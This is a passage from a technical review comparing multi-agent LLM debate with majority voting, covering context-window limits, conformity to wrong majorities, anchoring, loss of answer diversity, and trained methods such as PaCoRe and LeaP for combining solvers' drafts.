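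Choosing the best method for each question would have raised Llama's accuracy on MuSiQue to 57.7%, so it would be valuable to know in advance when to debate. Disagreement among the samples partly predicts when debate helps. On the 74 questions where Llama's three samples all differed, debate corrected 16 answers and made only two correct answers wrong. On the other 226, it introduced slightly more errors than it corrected.

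A rule that started a debate only after a three-way disagreement beat the best single method by 1.3 points for Llama and 1.7 for Ministral, but both gains could be due to chance. The rule also failed to start a debate on 31 of the 47 questions where debate helped Llama. By the paper's own counts, the vote was unanimous on 17 of those 31 questions and split two to one on 14, although the paper describes them all as unanimous wrong votes. The researchers did not try drawing more samples after a disagreement, which might have worked as well as a debate.

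Most of this evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which may be poor at evaluating each other's work. A model's ability may affect how much it gains from debate. In *When Debate Helps*, Qwen2.5-3B gained almost nothing over its first vote from five rounds of debate, while the newer Qwen3-4B made lasting gains. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

### Teams of different models

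Teams of different models are a natural remedy for shared errors. The models also start with different beliefs, so the simplest form of the martingale argument no longer applies.

Ferreira and colleagues compared debate with voting in 80 teams of three different models. Each team's vote was over nine independent answers, three from each member. Debate averaged 88.4% and the vote 89.4%. Weighting each member's vote by its accuracy when working alone increased the vote's lead from 1.0 to 1.35 points.

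The mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. But mixing models also helped the vote. In 19 cases, debate raised a team of weak or middling models at least 10 points above its best member. The average gain in those cases was 13.5 points from debate and 16.4 from a vote over the same models.

Some exceptions favoured debate. Teams of only strong models scored 0.4 points higher with debate than with voting. For teams of five solvers drawn from four models, debate and voting tied overall, but debate led by 2.8 points on MMLU when the weakest model filled two of the five places. These gains are small, and some would appear by chance with so many comparisons, but the result for strong teams fits the idea that better models make better use of what they read.

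Giving copies of one model different personas was a poor substitute for using different models. The researchers wrote 50 unusual personas, such as a Roman jurist and a Zen master who speaks in riddles. On CommonsenseQA, debate with three nearly identical personas was 7.3 points less accurate than debate without personas. More varied personas reduced accuracy less, but on average they still did not beat debate without personas.

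### Asking solvers to verify

A debate prompt can also ask solvers to check their peers' answers instead of merely considering them. *When Debate Helps* breaks the effect of a debate into three parts:

gain over the first vote = outvoted right answers recovered + new right answers − right votes lost.

In one experiment with four solvers based on Qwen3-4B, the first vote was right on 72.3% of 300 questions. On another 11.7%, at least one solver had the right answer but lost the vote. Debate corrected some of these, equal to 5.3% of all 300 questions. It also produced right answers on 0.7% where no solver had one at first, but lost the right answer on 2.0% where the vote had been correct. Overall, accuracy rose by 4.0 percentage points.

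That comparison gives the debate many more answers than the first vote. The main comparison is fairer because it uses a vote over 20 independent answers and a debate in which four solvers have written 16 answers after three rounds of exchange. Averaged over eight tests, debate scored 74.8% and the vote 71.6% with Qwen3-4B. With OLMo-3-7B, debate scored 60.1% and the vote 58.2%. The answer counts are similar, but they leave out the tokens that debating solvers read.

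Most of debate's lead over the vote with Qwen comes from 60 questions on moral reasoning, where debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without them, the lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8. Debate's score on those questions was also unstable, averaging 67.7% in five later runs of the same debate.

The vote beat debate in three of the four comparisons on competition mathematics. Debate led by 3 to 4 points on GPQA with both models, which is more encouraging because that test had 346 questions. But the solvers were limited to 4,096 tokens per answer on GPQA, the same limit that gave debate a false lead in the study by Ferreira and colleagues. The limit may not have mattered here, because these models usually write less than the reasoning models it affected in that study.

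The instruction to verify does not explain the gains. The researchers repeated the debates with an ordinary prompt that asked solvers to compare solutions and revise if needed. Final accuracy averaged 78.17% with the verification prompt and 78.10% with the ordinary one. If solvers check their peers' work, they seem to do so without being told to.

Choosing solvers that complement each other had more effect. The researchers created solvers by making small random changes to a model's weights, then picked four that tended to solve different questions. With Qwen3-4B, debates among these solvers averaged 76.2% when the researchers selected them using only agreement between answers, and 77.0% when they used an answer key. But a vote among altered copies chosen for individual accuracy reached 75.5%, so having different solvers accounted for much of the improvement, rather than their discussion.

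### Learning which messages to pass on

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim for debate in *Beyond Solo and Consistency*. They trained a small network to choose which messages each solver reads. Before each new round, the network scores the solver's own last answer and then each peer's for how useful it would be to that solver, based on the question, the messages already chosen and the solver's past behaviour. Training rewards the network when a message turns a wrong answer into a right one and penalises it when a message turns a right answer into a wrong one.

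A team of Grok 4.1 in non-reasoning mode, GPT-4.1-nano and Mistral Small 3.2 debated for three rounds. MATH-Hard contains problems from the top difficulty level of MATH. The table gives accuracy, with cost in brackets as a percentage of the full debate's cost. The voting row gives the best result among several ways of combining independent answers, and the last row gives the result when Grok revised its own answers without peers.

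| Method | MATH-Hard | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with trained pruning | 68.2% (99%) | 68.7% (98%) | 66.3% (99%) |
| Full debate, no training | 65.7% (100%) | 67.5% (100%) | 63.7% (100%) |
| Best vote | 64.0% (108%) | 63.3% (91%) | 66.2% (79%) |
| Grok revising alone | 54.2% (37%) | 66.8% (53%) | 62.2% (53%) |

These results are the best evidence so far that debate can beat a vote. Ye and colleagues say the results end the argument over whether debate is worthwhile, but each test set had only 100 questions. The 4.2-point lead on MATH-Hard is about four questions, and the lead on MMLU-Pro is less than one. The reported variation between repeated runs doesn't show how much the scores would change with a different 100 questions. For a single score near 66%, the standard error from the choice of questions is almost 5 points, although it is smaller for a difference between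 methods tested on the same questions.

The vote cost slightly more than the debate on MATH-Hard and slightly less on GPQA Diamond. On MMLU-Pro, the vote scored highest at 79% of the full debate's cost. Adding more answers lowered its accuracy to 64.5% at 99% of the debate's cost, 1.8 points below trained debate. Stopping the vote at its best point would have given nearly the same accuracy as the debate for about a fifth less money, but that comparison favors the vote because the stopping point was picked from the test results, and a user would have to choose it in advance.

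Training gives debate a further advantage. The network learned from 98 to 150 problems with known answers from each benchmark, while the vote learned from none. Those problems could also have taught a voting rule how much to trust each model. The researchers later repeated the MATH-Hard experiment with Grok 4.3 in place of Grok 4.1, which helps to separate the effects:

- trained pruning scored 65.2%
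- random pruning scored 63.8%
- the pruning network without training scored 63.3%
- the best vote scored 62.5%
- full debate scored 62.2%

Without training, debate and voting were within about a point of each other, and training added roughly two points.

Debate sometimes worked better without pruning. In another arrangement, all three solvers were copies of Mistral in the first round, GPT in the second and Grok in the third. Full debate without any training then scored 69.5% on MATH-Hard, the highest score on that test, while trained pruning scored 67.2%. On MMLU-Pro, trained pruning did better, scoring 68.0% to full debate's 66.0%.

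The case for communication is also stronger on mathematics than on science questions. On GPQA Diamond, Grok revising its own answers scored within two points of the trained debate at little more than half the cost, so most of debate's lead over voting there could come from revision. On MATH-Hard, Grok alone scored 14 points below the trained debate. A fairer test would train a voting rule on the problems used to train the debate, then compare the two methods on several hundred new problems.

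## Why can reading other solvers' work lower accuracy?

Reading uses tokens that a solver could have spent reasoning, and a solver that runs out of tokens may never reach an answer. Nguyen and colleagues built a theory from this tradeoff that predicts how large a debate should be. It explains why debate was much less accurate than voting in small context windows but nearly as accurate in large ones. Reading can also lower accuracy when solvers have plenty of tokens. They defer to wrong majorities, build on whatever claim comes first, and grow more alike in their answers, so a right answer held by only a few can disappear.

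### How reading reduces the room to reason

Suppose each solver has a window of *W* tokens for everything it reads and writes. The question takes *q* tokens, each peer's message takes *m*, and a fixed overhead takes *c*. In a debate among *n* solvers, where each reads only the latest message from each peer, the room left to reason is

*g* = *W* − *q* − (*n* − 1)*m* − *c*.

Reading other solvers' messages leaves a solver less room for its own reasoning. With a context window of 2,500 tokens, a question of 128 and messages of 320 each, an independent solver has 2,372 tokens left, ignoring overhead, which was 64 tokens in the experiments. In a debate of five, each solver reads four messages and has 1,092 tokens left. In a debate of eight, each reads seven messages and has 132 left.

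The effect on accuracy is far from proportional. Nguyen and colleagues capped a single solver's answers at seven lengths between 64 and 4,096 tokens and found an S-shaped curve. Accuracy stays near zero while the room is too short for a solution, climbs steeply around the usual length of one, and then levels off. They fitted it with

*a*(*g*) = *P* · *g*ˢ / (*g*ˢ + *g*₀ˢ),

where *P* is the ceiling, meaning the accuracy with unlimited room, *g*₀ is the room at which the solver reaches half its ceiling, and *s* sets the steepness.

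For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the fit gives a ceiling of 87.4%, a *g*₀ of 256 tokens and an *s* of 6.9. A solver in the debate of five therefore still reaches about 87% accuracy despite losing more than half its room, while a solver in the debate of eight reaches about 1%. This model's median solution length was 264 tokens, close to *g*₀, so the curve roughly follows the share of solutions that fit in the available room.

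For self-revision, the room is *W* − *q* − *m* − *c*, where *m* is now the length of the solver's own draft. In the smallest window tested, 1,200 tokens, two rounds of revision lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 44.3 points, depending on the model and task.

### Why a debate has a best size

Each extra solver adds a vote but takes *m* tokens of reasoning room from everyone. To weigh one against the other, the theory uses the right answer's lead over the most popular wrong answer. Write *e* for the error concentration, the share of wrong solvers that give that answer, since *c* is now the overhead. The lead is

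*d* = *a* − (1 − *a*)*e*.

Each solver scores +1 for the right answer, −1 for the most popular wrong answer and 0 for any other. The average score is the right answer's lead, *d*, and the right answer beats that wrong answer when the group's scores add up to more than zero. Chance affects that sum less as the effective number of votes, *N*, grows. In the theory, group sizes with a higher *d*√*N* therefore rank higher.

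The table shows this calculation for the example, using an error correlation of 0.35 and an error concentration of 0.4. Both are close to the values measured for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K.

| Solvers in the debate | Tokens left for each | Accuracy of each | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,372 | 87.4% | 0.82 |
| 3 | 1,732 | 87.4% | 1.09 |
| 5 | 1,092 | 87.4% | 1.19 |
| 6 | 772 | 87.4% | 1.22 |
| 7 | 452 | 85.7% | 1.20 |
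| 8 | 132 | 0.9% | −0.59 |

Adding solvers barely lowers each one's accuracy until the seventh, which lowers everyone's by 1.7 points. That loss outweighs the benefit of the added vote. The eighth leaves too few tokens for most solutions. A negative index means that a wrong answer is ahead in the vote, so further votes would only make it more likely to win. Eight independent solvers would each keep all 2,372 tokens and have an index of 1.25, higher than any debate in the table.

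The same trade-off between votes and room gives accuracy a single peak as the group grows, provided the window is small enough to matter and some group beats a lone solver. With correlated errors, the proportional gain in effective votes from adding a solver shrinks roughly as 1/*n*², while the proportional loss of lead grows without limit as the lead approaches zero. A larger window moves the peak towards larger groups, but by at most one solver for every *m* tokens added.

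These predictions need only measurements of solvers working alone. Nguyen and colleagues used them to choose a group size for each model, task and window, then tried every size to find the best one. The predicted size scored 1.4 points below the best on average. Always using one solver scored 4.1 points below the best, and always using the largest group scored 26.8 points below.

The theory is least accurate at the bottom of the curve because it keeps the error concentration fixed. Solvers limited to 64 tokens mostly produce no readable answer, so they agree on a wrong answer much less often than the formula assumes.

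### When communication pays

So far the messages have only taken up room. If they also help, they raise the ceiling by some amount Δ*P*. Write *f*(*g*) for the share of its ceiling that a solver reaches with *g* tokens, and *g*ᵢ for the room an independent solver has. Debate can beat a vote among the same number of independent solvers only if

Δ*P* · *f*(*g*) > *P* · [*f*(*g*ᵢ) − *f*(*g*)].

The rise in attainable accuracy must exceed the accuracy lost by having less room to reason. The left side multiplies the rise by *f*(*g*) because a solver with little room can use only part of it. In the example, a debate among five solvers loses less than a hundredth of a point, so almost any useful message would make up for the loss. With seven solvers, the messages would have to raise attainable accuracy by 1.7 points, and with eight, no possible rise would be enough.

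Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of reading a peer's answer by giving solvers 2,048 tokens to reason whether or not they had read one. Reading one answer raised Falcon3-7B's accuracy by 2.3 points on GSM8K and 4.1 on MMLU-Pro, but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 2.0 and 3.8. Qwen's drop therefore did not come from having fewer tokens to reason with.

Falcon's gain on GSM8K would satisfy the condition for a debate of five in the example window, yet voting matched or beat debate in 45 of the 49 settings tested with that model and task. Some of those settings had much smaller windows. The condition also assumes that reading doesn't make solvers' errors more correlated, but solvers tend to agree more after reading one another's answers. Each solver can then become more accurate without improving the vote.

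### The test in 980 settings

The main experiment tested five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B, Falcon3-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-12B) on 500 questions from each of GSM8K, MATH500, MMLU-Pro and CommonsenseQA. The researchers ran every model on every dataset with seven windows from 1,200 to 6,500 tokens and groups of two to eight solvers, which gave 980 settings. In each setting, they compared a debate with one round of revision against a vote among the same number of independent solvers with the same window.

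Voting matched or beat debate in 915 settings (93%), though many of these were near-ties. Voting was significantly better in 57% of the settings and debate in 0.5%, with no clear difference in the remaining 42.5%. Debate fell behind even though it generated more attempts, with each solver writing two answers.

Group size accounts for most of the average gap between voting and debate. Across all settings, voting averaged 69.3%, debate 55.0% and a lone solver 64.5%. When the researchers took the best debate size for each window and gave the vote the same number of solvers, debate averaged 67.8% and voting 69.4%. A developer who chose the size well would lose little accuracy by using debate instead of voting, but the solvers would still use extra compute to read each other's work.

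Some settings also left too few tokens for debate to work. In a 1,200-token window, the formula leaves 48 tokens for each solver in a group of four on GSM8K, and a negative number for larger groups. The experiment gave every solver at least 64 tokens, but that is still too few for most solutions. Voting led by 42.0 points in this window, and by 13.7 points without the settings that needed this minimum.

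The gap between debate and voting nearly closed as the window grew. For Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the researchers extended the windows to between 6,000 and 32,000 tokens and the groups to as many as 32 solvers. With each method at its best size, debate and voting both scored between 93.7% and 94.3%, and every difference was within the variation between runs. If the solvers' messages had helped much, debate would have overtaken voting when there was ample room, but it did not.

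Long prompts can confuse a model even when it has room to answer, so the researchers tested whether this caused the collapse. Moving the question to the end of the prompt, after the peers' messages, changed average accuracy by less than one point. They also raised the minimum room to reason in the worst case, eight solvers in a 1,200-token window, and accuracy recovered along the curve measured for a solver working alone. On GSM8K, accuracy was near its ceiling once each solver had 512 tokens, so the lack of room to reason accounts for nearly all of the loss.

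### Where the theory stops applying

All five models write short solutions, with a *g*₀ between 137 and 478 tokens. A reasoning model that needs 10,000 tokens would hit the same limit in a much larger window. Ferreira and colleagues observed this with Qwen3.5-27B on GPQA, where debates scored 24% in a window of about 16,000 tokens and 82% in one of 131,000. The effect therefore occurs in larger models too, although a large enough window removes it.

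The theory also assumes that reading and reasoning count toward the same limit. Many systems instead limit how much a solver may write and don't count what it reads. Messages then add expense and delay but don't reduce the room for reasoning, which amounts to setting *m* to zero in the formula. The theory then implies that the largest available group is best.

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) tested that case and found the opposite ranking. The study used Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and compared methods by estimated computing time, up to about 20 times that of a single attempt. It also tested mixture-of-agents, in which several solvers answer, the next layer of solvers reads those answers and writes improved ones, and a final model call combines them.

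| Method | Best configuration | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | | 64.3% |
| Vote | 10 samples | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 solvers, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 solvers, 4 layers | 71.4% |

Reading adds little by this measure. A processor can read a whole prompt at once, but it has to fetch the model's weights from memory again for every token it writes. The study's formulas and hardware figures imply that writing a token takes roughly 12 times as long as reading one. Nguyen and colleagues cite the result as an exception and attribute it to the separate contexts.

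Debate's 1.3-point lead is too small to show that it works better, because each score is uncertain by about 3 points either way and comes from the best of several configurations on the same questions. Mixture-of-agents' 2.7-point lead is more promising, and Wunderlich and colleagues found similar patterns on a second benchmark, but they did not test reasoning models.

Even here, more reading did not always help. Debate improved with up to four solvers and got worse with more, while extra rounds brought no reliable gain. Mixture-of-agents kept improving for longer, perhaps because solvers in each layer read only the previous layer's output, so the prompts don't grow. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found a steadier benefit from larger debates. Going from two solvers to six raised accuracy on MATH from 53.4% to 56.6%, while extra rounds again did little. Larger debates also have more votes, so this gain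 may not come from the messages.

### Deference to a wrong majority

Even with ample room, a solver can still lose a right answer by adopting a peer's wrong one. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five copies of GPT-4o answer questions from MMLU-Pro and kept the 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. Each copy then reconsidered its first answer under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing its peers' answers, and after seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

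Solvers changed 37.0% of their answers when they reconsidered alone. Of the answers they kept, they switched 29.3% to a peer's answer when they saw only their peers' choices. Those 960 switches corrected 349 wrong answers, made 295 right answers wrong, and replaced one wrong answer with another in 316 cases.

The number of peers holding an answer had a large effect. The researchers built sets of four peer answers with a known number of right ones:

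- with no right peer, solvers were right 5.6% of the time
- with one, against a wrong majority of three, 14.0%
- with two, 61.2%
- with three, 89.2%

One right peer therefore did little against three wrong ones. But solvers did more than count peers. When at least one peer had the right answer, wrong solvers switched to it about 8 percentage points more often than right solvers switched to a wrong one, after adjusting for how many peers supported the solver's own answer. Wrong solvers often had no right answer to switch to, though. Among those that had not changed their answers when working alone, 49.2% had no right peer, and only 11.3% faced a majority of right peers.

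Reading their peers' reasoning made individual solvers more accurate but did not improve the group's vote. On the disputed questions, solvers averaged 42.2% after reconsidering alone and 45.9% after reading their peers' reasoning. Over all 4,900 questions, the vote scored 77.35% in both conditions, because reading turned 107 group answers right and 107 wrong. Reading also used 57% more tokens.

Large models seem less likely to adopt a majority's wrong answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) placed models among seven peers and varied how many of them supported the right answer. When none did, models of up to 4 billion parameters adopted the wrong answer 27.8% of the time, compared with 10.4% for those of 7 to 14 billion and 7.1% for those of 27 billion or more. When two peers supported the right answer, the rate fell to 4.3% for the large models but barely changed for the others, which kept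 adopting the wrong answer until nearly a majority of peers supported the right one.

Bertalanič and Fortuna found no such improvement with size. In their debates among ten solvers, copies of Qwen2.5-7B gave the previous round's most common answer up to 85.5% of the time, and a preliminary run with the 32-billion-parameter version reached 95.4%. These rates are a poor measure of deference, though, because copies of one model often agree without influencing each other. On the test with the 85.5% rate, an average of 81.7% of solvers agreed after revising alone, compared with 90.1% after debate.

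Prompt layout can matter more than the model. When *Silent Dissent* (2026) hid each solver's own earlier answer while showing it a unanimous majority, the rate at which Qwen3.5-4B gave in rose from 8% to 89%. In all four models tested, the internal activity of solvers that had given in still represented the intermediate fact behind their original answer. Agreement at the end of a debate can therefore overstate how far the solvers have been persuaded, and the vote leaves out information that the dissenters still hold.

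A single bad source can lower accuracy with a larger model too. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave a false claim to one of three debating copies of gpt-oss-120b. On moral questions from the ETHICS benchmark, the group's accuracy fell by 17.5 points, to 71.1%. Without communication, the other two solvers could have outvoted the misled one whenever they agreed.

### Anchoring on the first claim

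In some debates solvers speak in turn, so the first speaker answers alone and the others respond to earlier answers. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) tested teams of one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one, using ten pairs of models and four multiple-choice tests. Each team's final answer was the majority answer after four rounds. The researchers changed only whether the stronger model spoke first or last.

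They measured influence on questions where the two sides had given different answers alone and the team chose one of them. The team chose the stronger model's answer 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. Team accuracy was 68.8% when the stronger model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last. An early answer from a weaker model can thus prevail over a better one that comes later, though the drop in accuracy was modest.

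Telling the stronger model to be less agreeable when it went last partly corrected the problem, raising its influence by 9.6 points and the team's accuracy by 1.6 points. Telling it to be more agreeable lowered accuracy by 5.1 points. Combining a less agreeable stronger model with more agreeable weaker ones increased the stronger model's influence further but reduced accuracy slightly, so the weaker models were contributing something. In either order, the team beat the stronger model's single answer, which averaged 62.3% accuracy. Xu and colleagues did not compare the teams with a vote over several of the stronger model's answers.

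When solvers debate in turns, the first claim anchors the discussion by shaping what the others write. This differs from a preference for text at the top of a prompt. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment that reordered finished answers within one prompt, and the later answers had more influence. Debates in which everyone answers before reading avoid anchoring in the first round, and Hao and colleagues found that the order of peers' answers had little effect on GPQA.

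The order in which solvers see their peers' answers can still matter when the most confident peer comes first, as in Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates. The solvers tended to follow that peer, but stated confidence was a poor guide to correctness. On GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B reported an average confidence of 97.9%, while 56.1% of its answers were right. It was only 2.4 points more confident in right answers than in wrong ones.

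### Loss of diversity

As solvers adopt each other's answers, the group has fewer distinct ones. Their errors become more correlated, which lowers the effective number of votes. The group can also lose its only correct answer, and then no vote or verifier can recover it from the final round.

Bertalanič and Fortuna tracked the share of GSM-Hard problems that at least one of the ten solvers answered correctly. Debate and self-revision start from the same first answers.

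| Model | First answers | After debate | After revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.7% | 64.5% | 70.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.3% | 48.7% | 54.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.0% | 67.0% |

Solvers that revised alone found more right answers with every model. Debate also found some, but for Qwen the share peaked at 66.3% after one exchange and then fell, so the second exchange lost more right answers than it added. Agreement rose at the same time. After debate, an average of 83.5% of Qwen's solvers gave the same answer, compared with 73.0% after revising alone.

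Ministral's losses were the largest. Over three runs of 100 problems, solitary revision succeeded and debate failed in 100 cases. In 96 of those cases, at least one debating solver started with the right answer, and in 56 a majority did. After reading their peers' work, Ministral's solvers abandoned 70% of their right answers.

The 350-token limit on GSM-Hard answers may explain part of that. When the researchers tried the same limit on MMLU-Hard, Ministral wrote such long responses to its peers that 82.2% of its answers were cut off or unreadable. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens fixed this, but solvers then gave the most common peer answer 80.5% of the time, up from 19.5%.

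Showing each Qwen solver two peers instead of nine doesn't solve this either. It removes most of the reading, yet on GSM-Hard the rate of giving the most common answer fell only from 73.4% to 69.4%. Raising the temperature to make the starting answers more varied helped little more. It lowered initial agreement by 8.9 points, but by the end of the debate the solvers agreed as much as before. Researchers have also tried delaying the exchange among agents that use tools, so that they explore privately before sharing anything.

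## Can models be trained or built to coordinate while they reason?

A model trained to combine other solvers' drafts can do better than a vote. In the clearest case, a small model trained this way scored four points higher on HMMT than a vote among copies of the same model, with both writing about the same number of tokens. Other methods, which let solvers read each other's work while they are still reasoning, can make each solver much more accurate, but in the best-documented case most of that gain disappears when the solvers vote. Few studies compare communicating solvers with independent ones that had similar training, and in those that do, the difference is often only a few problems.

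### Learning to combine drafts

In an ordinary debate, a solver gets its peers' answers in a prompt but has not been trained to use them. *PaCoRe* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to use such answers.

In PaCoRe's medium setting, 16 solvers work on the problem separately. Each writes a long chain of thought and then a short solution. The program discards the chain of thought and keeps the solution as a message. A last solver reads the question and all 16 messages, reasons about them, and writes the final answer. The largest setting starts with 32 solvers and adds a round in which four solvers each read all 32 messages and write a new one. The last solver then reads those four messages.

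In the largest setting, the 37 solvers together wrote about 1.8 million tokens per HMMT problem. Each solver had a limit of about 131,000 tokens, but it only had to fit the question, the messages and its own reasoning within that limit. When the researchers passed on the full reasoning chains instead of messages, accuracy fell as the number of drafts grew.

Combining drafts can produce an answer that none of them gave, which a vote cannot do. In the earlier number-base problem, suppose some drafts answer 21 because they leave out a divisor, and the rest answer 78 because they omit the condition on the base. A solver gets the right answer, 70, if it takes the divisors from a draft that answers 78 and the condition from one that answers 21.

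Models rarely make good use of drafts without training. On problems with short answers, they tend to pick the most common answer in the drafts. On programming problems, they often ignore the drafts and start afresh, which Hu and colleagues call "reasoning solipsism". This is probably because ordinary training rewards a model for solving a problem from the question alone, so it doesn't learn to use drafts. PaCoRe's starting model, RLVR-8B, wrote no better programs on LiveCodeBench when it was given more drafts.

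The researchers changed this with reinforcement learning. They gave the model a problem with 16 to 24 drafts, taken from RLVR-8B's 24 attempts at that problem, and rewarded the model when its own final answer was right. In mathematics, they first kept only problems that RLVR-8B had solved in one to eight of its 24 attempts, so copying the most common answer would often fail. They then narrowed the set to problems that the partly trained model solved only some of the time.

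As training went on, the model's solutions referred to the drafts more often. The model also found the right answer more often when every draft was wrong, though still less than 10% of the time. The second result is weak evidence that the model combined the drafts, because a solver that ignored them and started from scratch would sometimes succeed too.

### PaCoRe against a vote by the same model

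Hu and colleagues also had copies of the trained model work separately and vote, so the published experiments roughly separate the effect of training from that of communication. IMO-AnswerBench is a set of olympiad-level problems with short answers.

| Method | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, vote over 16 | 88.5% | 85.9% | 72.1% |
| Trained model, vote over 16 | 89.1% | 88.7% | 75.9% |
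| Trained model, combining 16 drafts | 92.5% | 92.9% | 77.3% |

With the trained model, voting and combining drafts used nearly the same number of tokens, about 860,000 to 870,000 per problem on HMMT. Voting with the starting model used 11% to 16% fewer tokens than combining drafts with the trained model. On HMMT, training added 2.8 points to the vote's score, and combining the drafts added another 4.2. On IMO-AnswerBench, training added 3.8 points and combining added 1.4.

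Adding more votes did not close the gap on either contest. With 256 solvers and 14 million tokens per problem, the trained model's vote reached 91.7% on HMMT, while combining 16 drafts reached 92.9% with a sixteenth of the tokens. On IMO-AnswerBench, the vote reached 77.1%, nearly matching the combined drafts.

The token counts leave out what the solvers read, but the messages are short compared with the chains of thought. Combining takes roughly twice as long as voting, and about three times as long in the largest setting.

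The comparison lacks a baseline in which the starting model is trained for equally long on solving problems alone. Voting over that model's answers might be more accurate than voting over answers from PaCoRe's model. When the researchers used PaCoRe's problems for ordinary reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter model, its AIME 2025 score rose from 81.4% to 83.2% and its LiveCodeBench score from 66.0% to 74.0%, so the problems are good training material even without drafts. The table shows how best to use PaCoRe's trained model, but it doesn't show that training for communication is a better use of training than more practice at solving problems alone.

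PaCoRe's best-known result is that its largest setting scored 94.5% on HMMT 2025, compared with 93.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5, a much stronger model. The difference is less than half a problem out of 30, and the two systems were not matched on tokens or elapsed time. GPT-5 wrote about 16,000 tokens per problem in a single attempt, while PaCoRe wrote over 100 times as many. GPT-5 also stayed ahead on LiveCodeBench, with 83.5% against 78.2%, and on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, with 26.0% against 16.0%. The result does show that a small model can use a very large token budget to improve its accuracy on competition mathematics, which voting alone did not achieve.

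There is no vote to compare with on programming tasks. PaCoRe raised the LiveCodeBench score from 70.6% for one attempt by the starting model to 75.8% with four drafts and 78.2% in the largest setting. It resolved 34.0% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified with four drafts, compared with 29.8% for one attempt. Both comparisons are between several attempts and one, so the extra attempts may explain part of the gain.

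### Repeating the combination

A program can also combine drafts repeatedly. In recursive self-aggregation, which Venkatraman and colleagues proposed in 2025, the model keeps a population of drafts. In each round, it draws small groups from the population, writes an improved draft from each group, and replaces the old drafts with the new ones. Each solver reads only a few drafts at a time, but a correct idea can still spread through the whole population over several rounds.

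PaCoRe's results suggest that the first round of combining drafts matters most. One round with 32 drafts gave 93.9% on HMMT, and the extra round with four more solvers raised this to 94.5%. The extra round raised the score of a version built on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which had more room to improve, from 40.4% to 41.9%. With eight drafts, that small model scored 35.2%. A model of the same size from *The Majority is not always right*, also trained to write an answer from several drafts, scored 32.1%.

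PaCoRe trains a model to read messages but not to write them, because a fixed rule cuts each draft down to its final solution. Ye and colleagues' pruning network learned which messages to pass on in a debate, but it did not change their content. Hu and colleagues propose training the reader and the messages together as future work.

### Exchanging summaries before the answer

PaCoRe's solvers finish their drafts before anyone reads them, so a solver may write tens of thousands of tokens that build on a bad start. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured how much a bad start lowers accuracy. It took wrong solutions to ten AIME problems, kept the first 15% of each, and had the model continue from there 16 times. Accuracy was nearly 20 points lower than when the model started from nothing, although it still had most of the solution left to write.

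The LeaP method interrupts all the solvers periodically, typically every 4,000 tokens. Each solver writes a summary of at most 256 tokens and receives up to four summaries from its peers. It then continues its chain of thought with those summaries in its context. The most successful version sends each solver the summaries that differ most from its own, measured by the number of character changes needed to turn one into the other. Choosing peers at random worked almost as well. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, averaged 71.8% over four tests with random peers and 72.0% with dissimilar ones.

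With LeaP, a bad start lowered the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's accuracy by 7.8 points instead of 19.9. With ordinary starts, LeaP raised the model's average accuracy on AIME 2024 from 64.5% to 77.3%. That average is for a single solver, but all 32 solvers in the group have to run to produce it, so the fair comparison is with a vote over 32 separate solvers, which scored 80.0%. A vote over the 32 communicating solvers scored 83.3%, a gain of one problem.

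The study also controls for training. The researchers fine-tuned three DeepSeek models on solutions a larger model wrote using LeaP, and fine-tuned copies of the same three on the larger model's ordinary solutions. The table gives the vote scores as problems solved out of 70, which come from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and a ten-problem olympiad set. Each vote is over 32 solvers.

| Model size | Untrained, separate | Untrained, LeaP | Fine-tuned, separate | Fine-tuned, LeaP |
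|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 27 | 26 | 31 | 33 |
| 7 billion | 42 | 44 | 44 | 47 |
| 14 billion | 48 | 49 | 50 | 52 |

At all three model sizes, fine-tuned solvers that communicated solved two or three more problems than fine-tuned solvers that did not, but a difference that small could be chance. (A second set of results in the paper gives 43 instead of 44 for the untrained 7-billion-parameter model with LeaP.) The gain for a single solver was much larger. Communication raised the fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over the three tests from 52.7% to 61.1%. Most of what a solver gets from its peers' summaries seems to be information that a vote would have captured anyway.

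LeaP did better on science questions. On GPQA Diamond, it raised the accuracy of a vote over eight solvers from 55.1% to 59.6% for the untrained 14-billion-parameter model and from 50.0% to 58.6% for the 7-billion-parameter one. LeaP also shortened the solutions on this test, which may have helped by keeping more solvers within their limit of 16,384 tokens, but the researchers did not test that explanation. Total token use was similar with and without LeaP, but not strictly matched.

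When the 14-billion-parameter solvers could exchange summaries only once, doing so after 4,000 tokens helped most, and doing so after 12,000 hardly helped. Among QwQ-32B solvers, 18% changed direction after reading summaries at 8,000 tokens, compared with 6% at 24,000. Accuracy rose as each solver read more summaries, from one up to four, then declined. QwQ-32B sometimes reasoned as if it were working alone and did not use the other solvers' summaries, much like the untrained models in PaCoRe.

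### Repeated discoveries

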